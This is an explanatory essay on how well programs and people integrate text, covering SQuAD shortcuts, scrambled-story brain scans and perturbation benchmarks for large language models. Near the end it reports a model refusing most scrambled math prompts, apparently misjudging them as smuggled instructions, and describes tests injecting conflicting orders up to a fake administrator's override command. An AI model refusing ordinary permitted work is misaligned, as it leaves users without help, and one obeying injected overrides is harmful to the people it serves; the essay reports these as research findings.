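A program can still answer some questions when most of the words are removed. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) describes a paragraph about the theft of emails from Sony Pictures and a question that asks when the hackers got in. The relevant text contains only one date, November 2014, so the word "When" is enough to find the answer. On the original SQuAD, BiDAF scored 77.2 with complete questions, 44.6 with only the first four words of each question, and 14.9 with only the first word. No unanswerable questions inflate these scores, so they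 are a better guide to how far a program can get using clues about the type of answer.

Unanswerable training questions can also make a model seem to understand negation. Sen and Saffari changed every question into its negative, for example from "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?", and checked whether the models still gave the old answer. The Natural Questions model nearly always did, and the SQuAD model almost never did. But 85% of the SQuAD training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never", so the model had probably learned to mark no answer when a question contained these words.

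### Most questions need only one sentence

The shuffling experiment does not show that BERT was unable to combine sentences. If a question depends on a single sentence, a program that can combine sentences and one that cannot may both find the answer, and changing the order of the sentences need not affect either. A small drop in the score could therefore mean that the program lacks the ability or that the questions did not require it.

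Most questions in SQuAD don't require the reader to combine information from different sentences. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of them and judged that 13.6% needed more than one sentence, including cases where the reader only had to connect a pronoun with the sentence before. In one of these, a sentence introduces the theatre galleries of a London museum, and the next says what "they" hold. Sugawara and colleagues cite another study that found that more than 90% of the original SQuAD questions need only one sentence.

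That sentence is usually easy to find. In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and it contained the answer for 76.3% of questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. When the researchers deleted every other sentence in the paragraph, BiDAF's score on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8. So for about three quarters of SQuAD, the other sentences didn't improve BiDAF's score.

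The 2019 study explains what researchers can learn by removing the information that a particular skill would use. If even one model still answers a question correctly, the question does not require that skill. If a model fails, the question might still not require the skill, because a different model could manage without it. Both results are about what the question requires, so a model that never needed a skill on a test may or may not have it.

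Sugawara and colleagues used this method on the original SQuAD. Shuffling the sentences lowered the larger BERT's score only from 91.5 to 90.3, while shuffling the words within each sentence lowered it to 62.1. Keeping only the content words, without words such as "of" and "the", still gave 80.7. Shuffling the sentences of HotpotQA, a dataset intended to have questions that combine several facts, lowered the score from 63.6 to 53.7. The drop may be larger because more of HotpotQA's questions depend on several sentences, but its texts are also longer.

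SQuAD is still a better test than some of its rivals. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on several datasets after making either the questions or the passages useless. On SQuAD, one network's score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 with only the passage and to 4.0 with only the question. The question-only score is so low partly because the format requires a program to mark the answer in the passage, which it has not received.

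Other tests were much easier to answer with part of the input missing. In the Children's Book Test, a program gets 20 sentences from a story and must fill in a missing word in the next one. For missing verbs, one model got 52.5% right with the story and 55.7% without it. In bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks about simple situations, a model given only the passages got more than half the answers right on most tasks. On one task it scored 60%, while the same kind of model scored only 39% when it was also given the questions.

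Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed", which is consistent with the shuffling results. A program needs both the question and the paragraph to do well on SQuAD, but it rarely needs to connect one part of the paragraph with another.

### A lost wallet and a wet dog

Researchers have to ask questions that require combining sentences to find out whether a program can do it. Stories suit this purpose because readers have to keep track of what happens. In doing so, readers build what psychologists call a situation model, a mental representation of the people, places, causes and times in a text. Psychologists have studied situation models in people partly by scrambling stories.

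Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis give an example from a children's story by Laura Ingalls Wilder in "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", a chapter of their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. A boy called Almanzo finds a wallet in the street and asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. When Almanzo shows him the wallet, Mr. Thompson snatches it, counts the money twice, and says with relief that the boy didn't steal any.

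The story doesn't say why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, but people have no trouble explaining it. He thought his wallet was in his pocket, the question made him doubt it, and he could check by feeling the pocket from outside. Readers also know that people can drop things without noticing, and that they check quickly when the thing matters. If asked whether Mr. Thompson knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke, readers can answer no, but a program that can only highlight words in the story has no suitable words to highlight. SQuAD's format therefore excludes some of the questions that would best test whether a program has followed a story.

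In November 2018, Marcus and Davis entered the story into a leading model on a research institute's website and asked four simpler questions. The model correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But when asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it said Mr. Thompson had found the wallet. These mistakes would be odd for a reader who had followed the story, but four questions to one model only illustrate the problem and can't show how common it is.

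A team at the company Elemental Cognition, including David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, tried to design a proper test of reading comprehension. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020), they argued that test designers had been collecting questions that seemed difficult instead of deciding what a reader ought to know after reading a passage. They compared this to training for a sprint by doing whatever gym exercises look hard. People who write questions also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, although a program may not know it.

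For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four kinds of question, based on research into what human readers pay attention to:

- Where is everyone and everything, and where do events happen?
- What happens, in what order, and how long does each situation last?
- How does one event or situation physically lead to another?
- How do the characters' beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to their actions?

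In their example story, it is raining when Allie arrives. Rover the dog runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back inside. A good reader can tell that Rover is in the house at the end and that it is still raining. To explain why he went in, the reader has to compare staying dry inside with being rained on outside, and know that most dogs prefer to be dry. The explanation connects Rover's location, the weather and his preferences, so a reader could not find it by choosing the best-matching sentence.

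The team tried the idea on two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. RACE uses multiple-choice questions. These can include answers that the text never states, but they may also give programs extra clues. For example, Si, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on passages whose words were in random order (*What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, 2019). BERT still got 56.6% right on the high-school exams, compared with 64.7% after normal training and 25% for guessing.

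XLNet, a language model similar to BERT, had scored about 82% on RACE. The new test had 201 questions about the two stories. In one story, a man tricks a Mr. Green into driving him home by pretending to guide him to a hotel, and one question is about how the man's directions turned out. XLNet got 37% of the questions right, compared with 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two people.

Each question also had at least one variant that asked for the same information in different words. When a question counted as correct only if every version was answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the human average to 93%. Dunietz and colleagues take XLNet's larger fall as a sign that many of its correct answers came from luck or unreliable cues. But part of the larger fall follows from XLNet's lower starting score. A program with an independent 37% chance of answering each version correctly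 would get two versions right about 14% of the time, so XLNet was slightly more consistent than that. The same calculation for people gives 92%.

The 37% is more informative, but it doesn't measure only whether XLNet could combine sentences. The questions had five options on average, while those in RACE have four. The researchers split questions with extra options into several and counted an answer as right only if XLNet chose it every time. They also wrote wrong answers that reused words from the story near the relevant place, much as Jia and Liang had done with Jeff Dean. XLNet could therefore have missed some questions because it picked answers that repeated the story's words, even where one sentence held the right answer.

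## How people's brains build up the meaning of a story

People had little trouble with the story questions that XLNet mostly got wrong. Psychologists usually explain such success by saying that readers build a situation model. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch introduced the term in *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), where they distinguished the model from a reader's memory of the exact wording and from the ideas the sentences state. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues later proposed that readers track time, place, characters, causes and goals, and update the model when any of these changes.

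Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) tested a small part of how readers build up a story's meaning in *Mental Models Contribute to Foregrounding during Text Comprehension*. In one of their stories, a man either puts on his sweatshirt or takes it off, and then goes jogging. The text follows him around a lake without mentioning the sweatshirt again. They then showed readers the word "sweatshirt" and asked whether it had appeared in the story. Readers recognised it faster if the man was wearing it. The two versions have almost the same words, so the difference probably came from where readers thought the sweatshirt was. Keeping track of it for another sentence or two is a modest case of passage integration.

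### One story in five versions

In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) looked for this kind of accumulation in the brain. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner listened to "Pie-man", a seven-minute story that Jim O'Grady had told to a live audience in New York. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which are a slow, indirect sign of nerve activity. The researchers also played the story backward, and in versions where they had cut the recording into words, sentences or paragraphs and shuffled the pieces. Fifteen people took part, and the analysis of each version used 11 of them.

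The researchers measured how similar the responses were across listeners. For each small block of brain tissue, they correlated each listener's signal over the course of the story with the average signal of the others, then averaged these correlations. The correlation is close to 1 if the signal rises and falls at the same moments in everybody, and close to 0 if the timing is unrelated. A region's response counts as reliable if the correlation is higher than expected by chance. This method is useful for something as complicated as a story because researchers don't have to know in advance what a region responds to.

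| Version | Pieces | Average length of a piece | Regions that needed at least this much order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | – | – | Early auditory cortex (needed none) |
| Words shuffled | 608 | 0.7 s | Areas next to the early auditory cortex |
| Sentences shuffled | 69 | 7.7 s | Posterior superior temporal gyrus |
| Paragraphs shuffled | 11 | 38.1 s | Temporo-parietal junction, precuneus |
| Intact | – | – | Medial prefrontal cortex |

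The early auditory cortex responded reliably even when the story was played backward and made no sense. Regions further along the temporal lobe responded reliably only to whole words, and then only to whole sentences. The temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and the precuneus, on its inner surface, did so only when listeners heard whole paragraphs. For one frontal region, the paragraphs also had to be in the right order. The change between these kinds of region was gradual.

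In the regions that needed whole paragraphs, signals fluctuated about as much during the other versions as during the intact story, but the fluctuations no longer matched from one listener to another.

Lerner and colleagues also checked whether a region responded to a sentence the same way regardless of what came before it. They put the responses to the shuffled sentences back into story order and compared them with the responses to the intact story. The two matched in the posterior superior temporal gyrus, so its response to a sentence hardly depended on the preceding context. At the temporo-parietal junction, the reordered responses matched for paragraphs but not for sentences, and in the medial prefrontal cortex neither matched. The result partly depends on how consistent a region's responses are across listeners, because averaging inconsistent responses leaves little to match. The researchers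 also had to leave out sentences shorter than six seconds, 46% of the total, because the blood signal is slow.

The times in the table can differ between experiments. *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), an earlier study that used silent films, put the temporo-parietal junction at about 36 seconds, similar to the later result, but the precuneus at only about 12 seconds, compared with about 30 in the story experiment. Lerner and colleagues expected some variation. A sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed is still easy to understand, so they thought the amount of information should matter more than the number of seconds.

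BERT's performance on SQuAD dropped only slightly when researchers shuffled the sentences. A person could probably answer most of those questions from a shuffled paragraph too, so the result doesn't show that BERT and these listeners respond to shuffling in opposite ways. The scanner study measured brain responses, and asked questions only in a simple questionnaire to confirm that people had been listening.

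### Why a region might need whole paragraphs

Everybody who heard the shuffled sentences heard them in the same order, so a region that simply added up the last 40 seconds of sound should have responded alike in every listener. Instead, the listeners seem to have stopped interpreting what they heard in the same way. This could be because nobody could build a proper situation model from sentences in random order, but boredom would have a similar effect. A shuffled story is tedious, and listeners whose minds wander will not all think about the same thing. The end-of-session questionnaire can't rule out boredom.

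Listeners can also disagree because each has successfully combined the sentences in a different way. In *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension*, two groups heard the same story after receiving different framing. They interpreted it differently, and some of their brain activity also differed modestly. Low agreement among listeners therefore does not necessarily mean that they understood little.

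Another possibility is that some of these regions respond to a particular subject that only a coherent story brings up. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, review evidence that part of the right temporo-parietal junction responds when people think about someone's beliefs. It responds strongly to a passage that requires readers to infer what a character believes, but not to a similar one that requires an inference about a physical representation. It also responds to silent films about people's thoughts. If shuffling a story makes the characters' beliefs impossible to follow, such a region could lose its usual response even if it plays no general role in connecting sentences.

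Casto and colleagues propose that the brain's language areas produce only a shallow representation of meaning and pass it to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. One piece of evidence is that the language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. Damage to these areas can also leave a person's knowledge and reasoning intact. If so, several specialised regions might contribute to a situation model, and there may be no single place where the brain puts a story together. Casto and colleagues think researchers should recheck some early findings about story regions, because averaging many people's scans blurs neighbouring regions that are distinct in each person. Lerner and colleagues also mapped seven listeners individually and saw the same overall pattern, but these individual maps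 don't separate regions by what they do.

The proposal is an opinion piece, and its evidence is strong for thinking about minds but much weaker for most of its other claims. Casto and colleagues also point out that activity in one of these regions does not prove understanding, because a person can try to picture a confusing description and fail.

The scrambled-story experiment is good evidence that some regions' responses depend on the story's order over tens of seconds, but it doesn't show how the brain combines the meanings. In the story about Rover, a person has to work out that the dog went back inside because he disliked the rain. Even if a scanner showed that a region responds similarly in everyone who hears that story, researchers still wouldn't know whether or how the region represents "because".

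### Moses and the ark

People don't always combine what they read into an accurate model, even when the text is short and they know the relevant facts. The best-known demonstration is the "Moses illusion", which Erickson and Mattson described in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah and the experimenters had told them that some questions would contain mistakes. Moses fits well enough because he is also an old man from the Bible with a connection to water, but readers notice the mistake when the question uses a name like Nixon.

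Fernanda Ferreira and other psychologists call this sort of reading "good-enough" processing. In one of their experiments, people read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." "The baby" is the subject of "spit up", so Anna must be dressing herself. Many readers work out that the baby spat up but still say afterwards that Anna dressed the baby, even though the two interpretations cannot both be right. Casto and colleagues give another example, "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to explain it.

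Readers can also miss a conflict between sentences. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave school students short paragraphs containing two contradictory statements, and many did not report the contradiction. A program that did the same on a reading test would look as if it had failed to connect the sentences in the passage.

In these mistakes, as in the "Jeff Dean" error on SQuAD, the reader accepts a close match without checking the detail that rules it out. Shallow reading saves effort, and Casto and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listening to a spouse complain. They leave open how much everyday understanding is this shallow, and say that researchers have not agreed on a behavioural test of how deeply someone has understood a text. A fair comparison should therefore give people and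 programs the same questions and not assume that people always build a full situation model.

### A long window or a running summary

Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer takes in a stretch of text called the context window, and it can consult the exact wording of anything earlier in that window as it processes each word. By contrast, according to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, memory limits prevent people listening to a story from keeping the detailed wording of what came earlier.

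*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (Tikochinski et al., 2025) compared the two ways of handling context using fMRI recordings from 219 people who had listened to spoken stories. Studies of this kind usually run the story's text through a language model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts activity in each part of the brain from those numbers, and test it on recordings they didn't use for fitting. If one way of producing the numbers leads to better predictions than another, its numbers contain more of the information that varies with brain activity.

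The language models predicted brain activity well only when they received windows of up to a few dozen words. Tikochinski and colleagues then built an alternative model that combined the most recent text with a running summary of everything earlier. At the 2,000th word of a story, an ordinary model with a long enough window could use all 2,000 words at once, while the alternative would have the last few dozen and a summary of the rest. The alternative model predicted activity significantly better in the higher-order regions that process information over long periods.

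Tikochinski and colleagues conclude that the brain, unlike a language model, builds up context incrementally. This is plausible, and would explain why people remember the gist of a story but forget the wording. But the study compares models, and a model that predicts brain activity better doesn't necessarily use the same procedure as the brain. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) treats successful prediction only as a sign that a model's numbers contain information that varies systematically with brain activity. A running summary might predict activity in these regions simply because both change slowly, for instance if the activity follows a listener's mood or interest in the plot.

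More recent work gives some support to the idea of a limited span. Staub, Rabe and colleagues (2025), in *Coherence in the brain unfolds across separable temporal regimes*, scanned one man for more than seven hours while he listened to thirteen crime stories. They used a language model to compute a running trace of each story's meaning, in which older material gradually lost weight, and varied how quickly it faded. Changes in the trace predicted brain activity most consistently when the fading was moderate, especially in the precuneus and other regions with long windows in Lerner's experiment. The effects were fairly weak and came from a single listener, but the many hours of recordings let the researchers test whether the result held from story to story. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* reports a similar pattern for conversation, with the best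 predictions at intermediate lengths of context.

In *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) gave models film clips of 3 to 24 seconds and tested how well they predicted the brain activity of four people watching the films. For one model that processes both pictures and sound, the prediction score rose from 0.67 with the shortest clips to 0.943 with the longest. (A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted a viewer's brain activity as well as the other viewers' recordings did.) Models that used only the pictures improved very little. The improvement with longer clips doesn't conflict with the results of Tikochinski and colleagues, because 24 seconds at the pace of "Pie-man" contains only about 35 words, which is within the few dozen that worked well in their study. Researchers would need to test clips of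 several minutes to find out whether the improvement stops.

The question may be difficult to settle by matching models to brains. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the order of processing steps inside language models with the order of activity in the brain. The two corresponded both for transformers, which look back at the earlier text, and for state-space models, which instead carry information forward in a hidden state that they keep updating. If both kinds of model resemble the brain on this measure, researchers can't use the resemblance to tell which way of handling context the brain uses.

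The brain could also keep something between a single summary of the story so far and a full copy of the text. *Time-Local Transformer* describes a language model that does this by replacing the fixed window with a compressed timeline of the recent past, which is precise for the latest words and increasingly coarse for older ones.

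## Large language models on altered problems and long texts

The reading programs that were misled by the sentence about Jeff Dean had each learned a single task from a single dataset. Large language models learn from far more varied text, and people use them for almost anything they can type. This makes their brittleness harder to measure, because hardly anybody outside the companies that build them knows what the training data contain, and a question that looks new may already be in the data. One practical way to test the models despite this is to take problems that a model can solve, change them in ways that should not matter, and count how many it still solves.

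Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested 25 language models on altered school mathematics problems. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They showed each model eight solved examples before every question.

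### Oliver's kiwis

In one of the problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which had the best score on problems like this, made a similar mistake with a shopping list. The items cost $291 at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

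The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

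Changing the names and numbers in the problems slightly affected some models' scores and did not affect others. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems were in the training data, which would have made the scores in the first column too high.

The extra conditions add chances to make a mistake. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In the longer version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and any bill above $10 is discounted by 25%, so the answer is $18. A person's accuracy would fall too, so this column is weak evidence of brittleness.

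As the last column shows, even giving a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained only problems in which all the information was needed, so the models learned to turn every statement into an operation. This would be a shortcut like the one in the example of cows on grass. Using every number works on nearly all school problems but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number.

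Schoolchildren also learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, and some of them would probably subtract the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a change of names would not affect a student who understood the mathematics, but they gave the altered problems only to models. Some of the clauses are also rather odd. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a reader could wonder why the donation is mentioned.

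A few of the published scores look like copying errors. On the original problems, the base version of Gemma 7B scored 50 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 33, yet their scores are identical on four of the five altered sets. If the base model's score is wrong, its drop from 50.0 to 25.6 on problems with new names and numbers, the largest in the study, is invalid.

### A hundred questions are not many

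The small falls in the second column led to a long argument about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on altered sets with its one score on the original problems, and treated the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, uses a recent paper to show how basic statistics can change such conclusions. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the objection that the original score is also only an estimate. A model that gets nine questions in ten right on average can easily score 87 or 93 on a particular hundred, and Gemma 2 27B lost less than four points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant on these assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

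Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models and analysed it more carefully. For each model they fitted the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_q,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered version, and $u_q$ adjusts for the difficulty of question $q$. If $\beta_1$ is clearly below zero, changing the names and numbers lowers accuracy. They refitted the formula on 2,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much $\beta_1$ could vary by chance.

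The change was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. This count is based on a slightly lenient standard because it isn't corrected for testing 20 models. If none of the changes mattered, one in 20 would still appear significant by chance.

Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the altered problems contained larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers written as digits in a problem. The original kiwi problem would score log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, and each extra digit would add roughly 1. After they accounted for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, Microsoft's phi-2, still lost accuracy on the altered problems when the researchers reworded the worked examples, but not when it wrote a short program and the computer did the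 arithmetic. It had apparently chosen the right calculations but made mistakes in carrying them out.

This is a good correction to the original claim, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With 100 questions, the test would often miss a real drop of two or three points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, where GPT-4o lost about 32 points and Phi-3-mini lost more than 60, drops clearly too large to be due to chance.

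Changing the numbers in a problem can still make newer models less accurate. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers but kept them small and the steps the same. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the models they tested (a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B) fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two collections of shorter problems, it mostly stayed at 98% or above.

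The 26-point drop probably overstates the problem. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had already answered correctly, so a model that is right nine times out of ten would get some of them wrong on a second attempt even if they were unchanged. Software also generated the new problems and their answers. It checked them at several stages, but any wrong answers it missed would count against the model, and such errors seem more likely with GSM8K's longer problems.

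### Competition problems written backwards

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of math problems without changing the mathematics. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and applied 13 changes to each. Three alter the wording, for instance by putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Three interleave the problem with a second one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word. The last four lay the text out in a grid, for instance as a "snake" that runs down the first column and up the second. The model also gets a plain description of how to undo each change, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

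The benchmark covers three leading commercial models of early 2026 and five open-weight models from 2025, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open-weight models, Nemotron-7B did worst, with an average loss of 53% or 54% (the paper gives both figures), and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. On some changes, individual models got nothing right.

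Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but this was because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. Users can at least see a refusal, but it isn't evidence that the model had detected a limit to its abilities, because it may have been able to solve the problems.

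The open-weight models' failures come partly from how they process text. A language model takes in text as tokens, usually whole words or chunks of words, and writing a word backwards breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. Changes that only replaced words did much less damage. The snake's direction also affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the snake ran along the rows and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, and Qwen3-30B went from 16% to about 1%.

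The open-weight models were older and some were very small, so this does not show that open-weight models in general are brittle and commercial ones are not. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a model that uses most of those tokens to unscramble the question may run out before it starts on the mathematics.

They call the changes trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule. The rules are easy to understand, but separating two problems whose letters alternate would be slow, and most people would make a mistake. Even after undoing the changes, most people couldn't solve the AIME problems.

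### Slipped keys

Typing errors are a more realistic test than ciphers, and the best models seem less robust to them. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a tenth of the words in four benchmarks, including GSM8K, by replacing one character with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. Neighbouring-key errors reduced GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding "um" or "you know" did hardly any harm, which suggests that the longer input was not the problem.

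This seems to conflict with GPT-5.4's loss of only 3% on backwards and interleaved text. One difference is that Golikov and colleagues' changes can always be reversed, while a typing error may not be. If a typo turns 44 kiwis into 45, the question has a different answer. Zhu and colleagues report that damage to numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, also added spelling mistakes to GSM8K problems but threw out any version in which the numbers had changed. Two of the models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well on the remaining versions as on clean text. So a good part of the losses in mathematics probably came from numbers that could no longer be recovered. This can't explain all the losses, because Zhu and colleagues' other three benchmarks test reading and common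 sense.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how large the effect is on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. The average drop across these errors and three gentler kinds of change, such as rewording and extra punctuation, was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 11.5 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the changes, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the information needed to answer.

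Even these figures are on the high side, because Romanou and colleagues report the most damaging version of each kind of change and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Still, a few points matter when companies compare models by fractions of a point. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

### Conflicting orders and impossible questions

Golsefid's study covers much more than spelling. It expands the same 100 problems used in *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 tests of seven kinds, most of them at five levels of severity. The four models are not recent. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini in the first half of 2025.

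Golsefid defines a collapse as a fall below 80% of a model's normal accuracy. Rewording the problem or changing its layout made no model collapse. Irrelevant sentences, which had greatly reduced accuracy in 2024, had almost no effect on o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed even at the mildest level. This looks like real progress between generations of models, although the added sentences may have been easier to ignore than a clause about the kiwis in the question.

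All four models collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. These ranged in severity from a hint containing a word like "perhaps" to a supposed administrator's command to override the task. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed only at the most severe level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth and GPT-4o-mini at the second. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct throughout. That is the safe policy if a stranger has inserted the command into a document, but a user who writes "ignore the question" in their own message may want the model to do so.

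The seventh kind of test makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should say so. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model always objected clearly.

| What is wrong with the question | Range of scores across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It cites made-up evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| It asks for something nobody can know yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| It refers to something that does not exist | 0.33–0.67 |
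| Its premise is impossible | 0.07–0.08 for three models, 0.47 for Phi-4-mini |

In an invented example of the last kind, Ann takes 15 apples from a box of 10. Given problems like this, most of the models simply did the subtraction. o4-mini, the strongest of the four on ordinary problems, did no better on these than GPT-4o-mini, and the weakest model did best.

The prompt required a final number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models still flagged missing information under the same prompt. The grading is also a little unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini scored these answers, including its own. Golsefid recommends checking a sample against human judgements.

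These results bear on McCarthy's second fault, the failure to recognise one's own limits. The models did much better than MYCIN, but unevenly. A model has to detect a missing number because it can't finish the calculation without it. It can still calculate from an impossible premise, so someone has to check whether the result makes sense for real apples and boxes. Detecting a flawed question is also different from detecting one's own weakness. The kiwi problem is a sound question, and o1-mini answered it wrongly with no sign of doubt.

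### Finding a sentence and following a book

School problems are only a few sentences long, so they can't test whether a model can follow a novel. Many models now accept a whole book at once. Developers often test this with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which they hide one odd sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. Like most SQuAD questions, this test requires a model to find one sentence but not to connect it with any other.

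Suppose a housekeeper in a detective novel tells the inspector in chapter 2 that she can't read, then glances at a letter in chapter 30 and burns it. A model needs only one sentence to confirm that she burned the letter. To judge whether she lied, it has to connect two sentences hundreds of pages apart and understand why someone who can't read would have no reason to burn that particular letter.

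Marzena Karpinska and colleagues built an early test of this kind, called NoCha, in 2024. Readers of 67 recent works of fiction wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ only slightly, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that labels every claim true would score zero. Because the books were new, the models' training data was unlikely to include discussions of them.

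People who had read the books got about 97% of the pairs right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%, and no open-weight model clearly beat guessing, even though such models did well at finding sentences hidden in long texts. Models were much better at judging claims that a single sentence could settle than claims that depended on the whole book.

This sounds like a failure to combine information, but it could also come from many small failures to find it. If a claim depends on five facts and a model finds each one 90% of the time, it will find all five only 59% of the time. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model the five relevant passages and asking again. If it still got the answer wrong, the problem would be combining them.

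The human figure also depends on how much time people get. In December 2024, Yushi Bai and colleagues published LongBench v2, another long-text test, with 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and o1-preview got 57.7%. The questions differ from NoCha's, but the time limit alone would lower the human score a lot, because nobody can read a novel in 15 minutes. The model scores on both tests are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

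Some of the 2026 experiments used longer inputs, but mainly to test whether models could ignore irrelevant material. When Golsefid added unnecessary detail to the school problems, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as before, but GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed at the third level. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. All the open-weight models they tested did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models were less affected.

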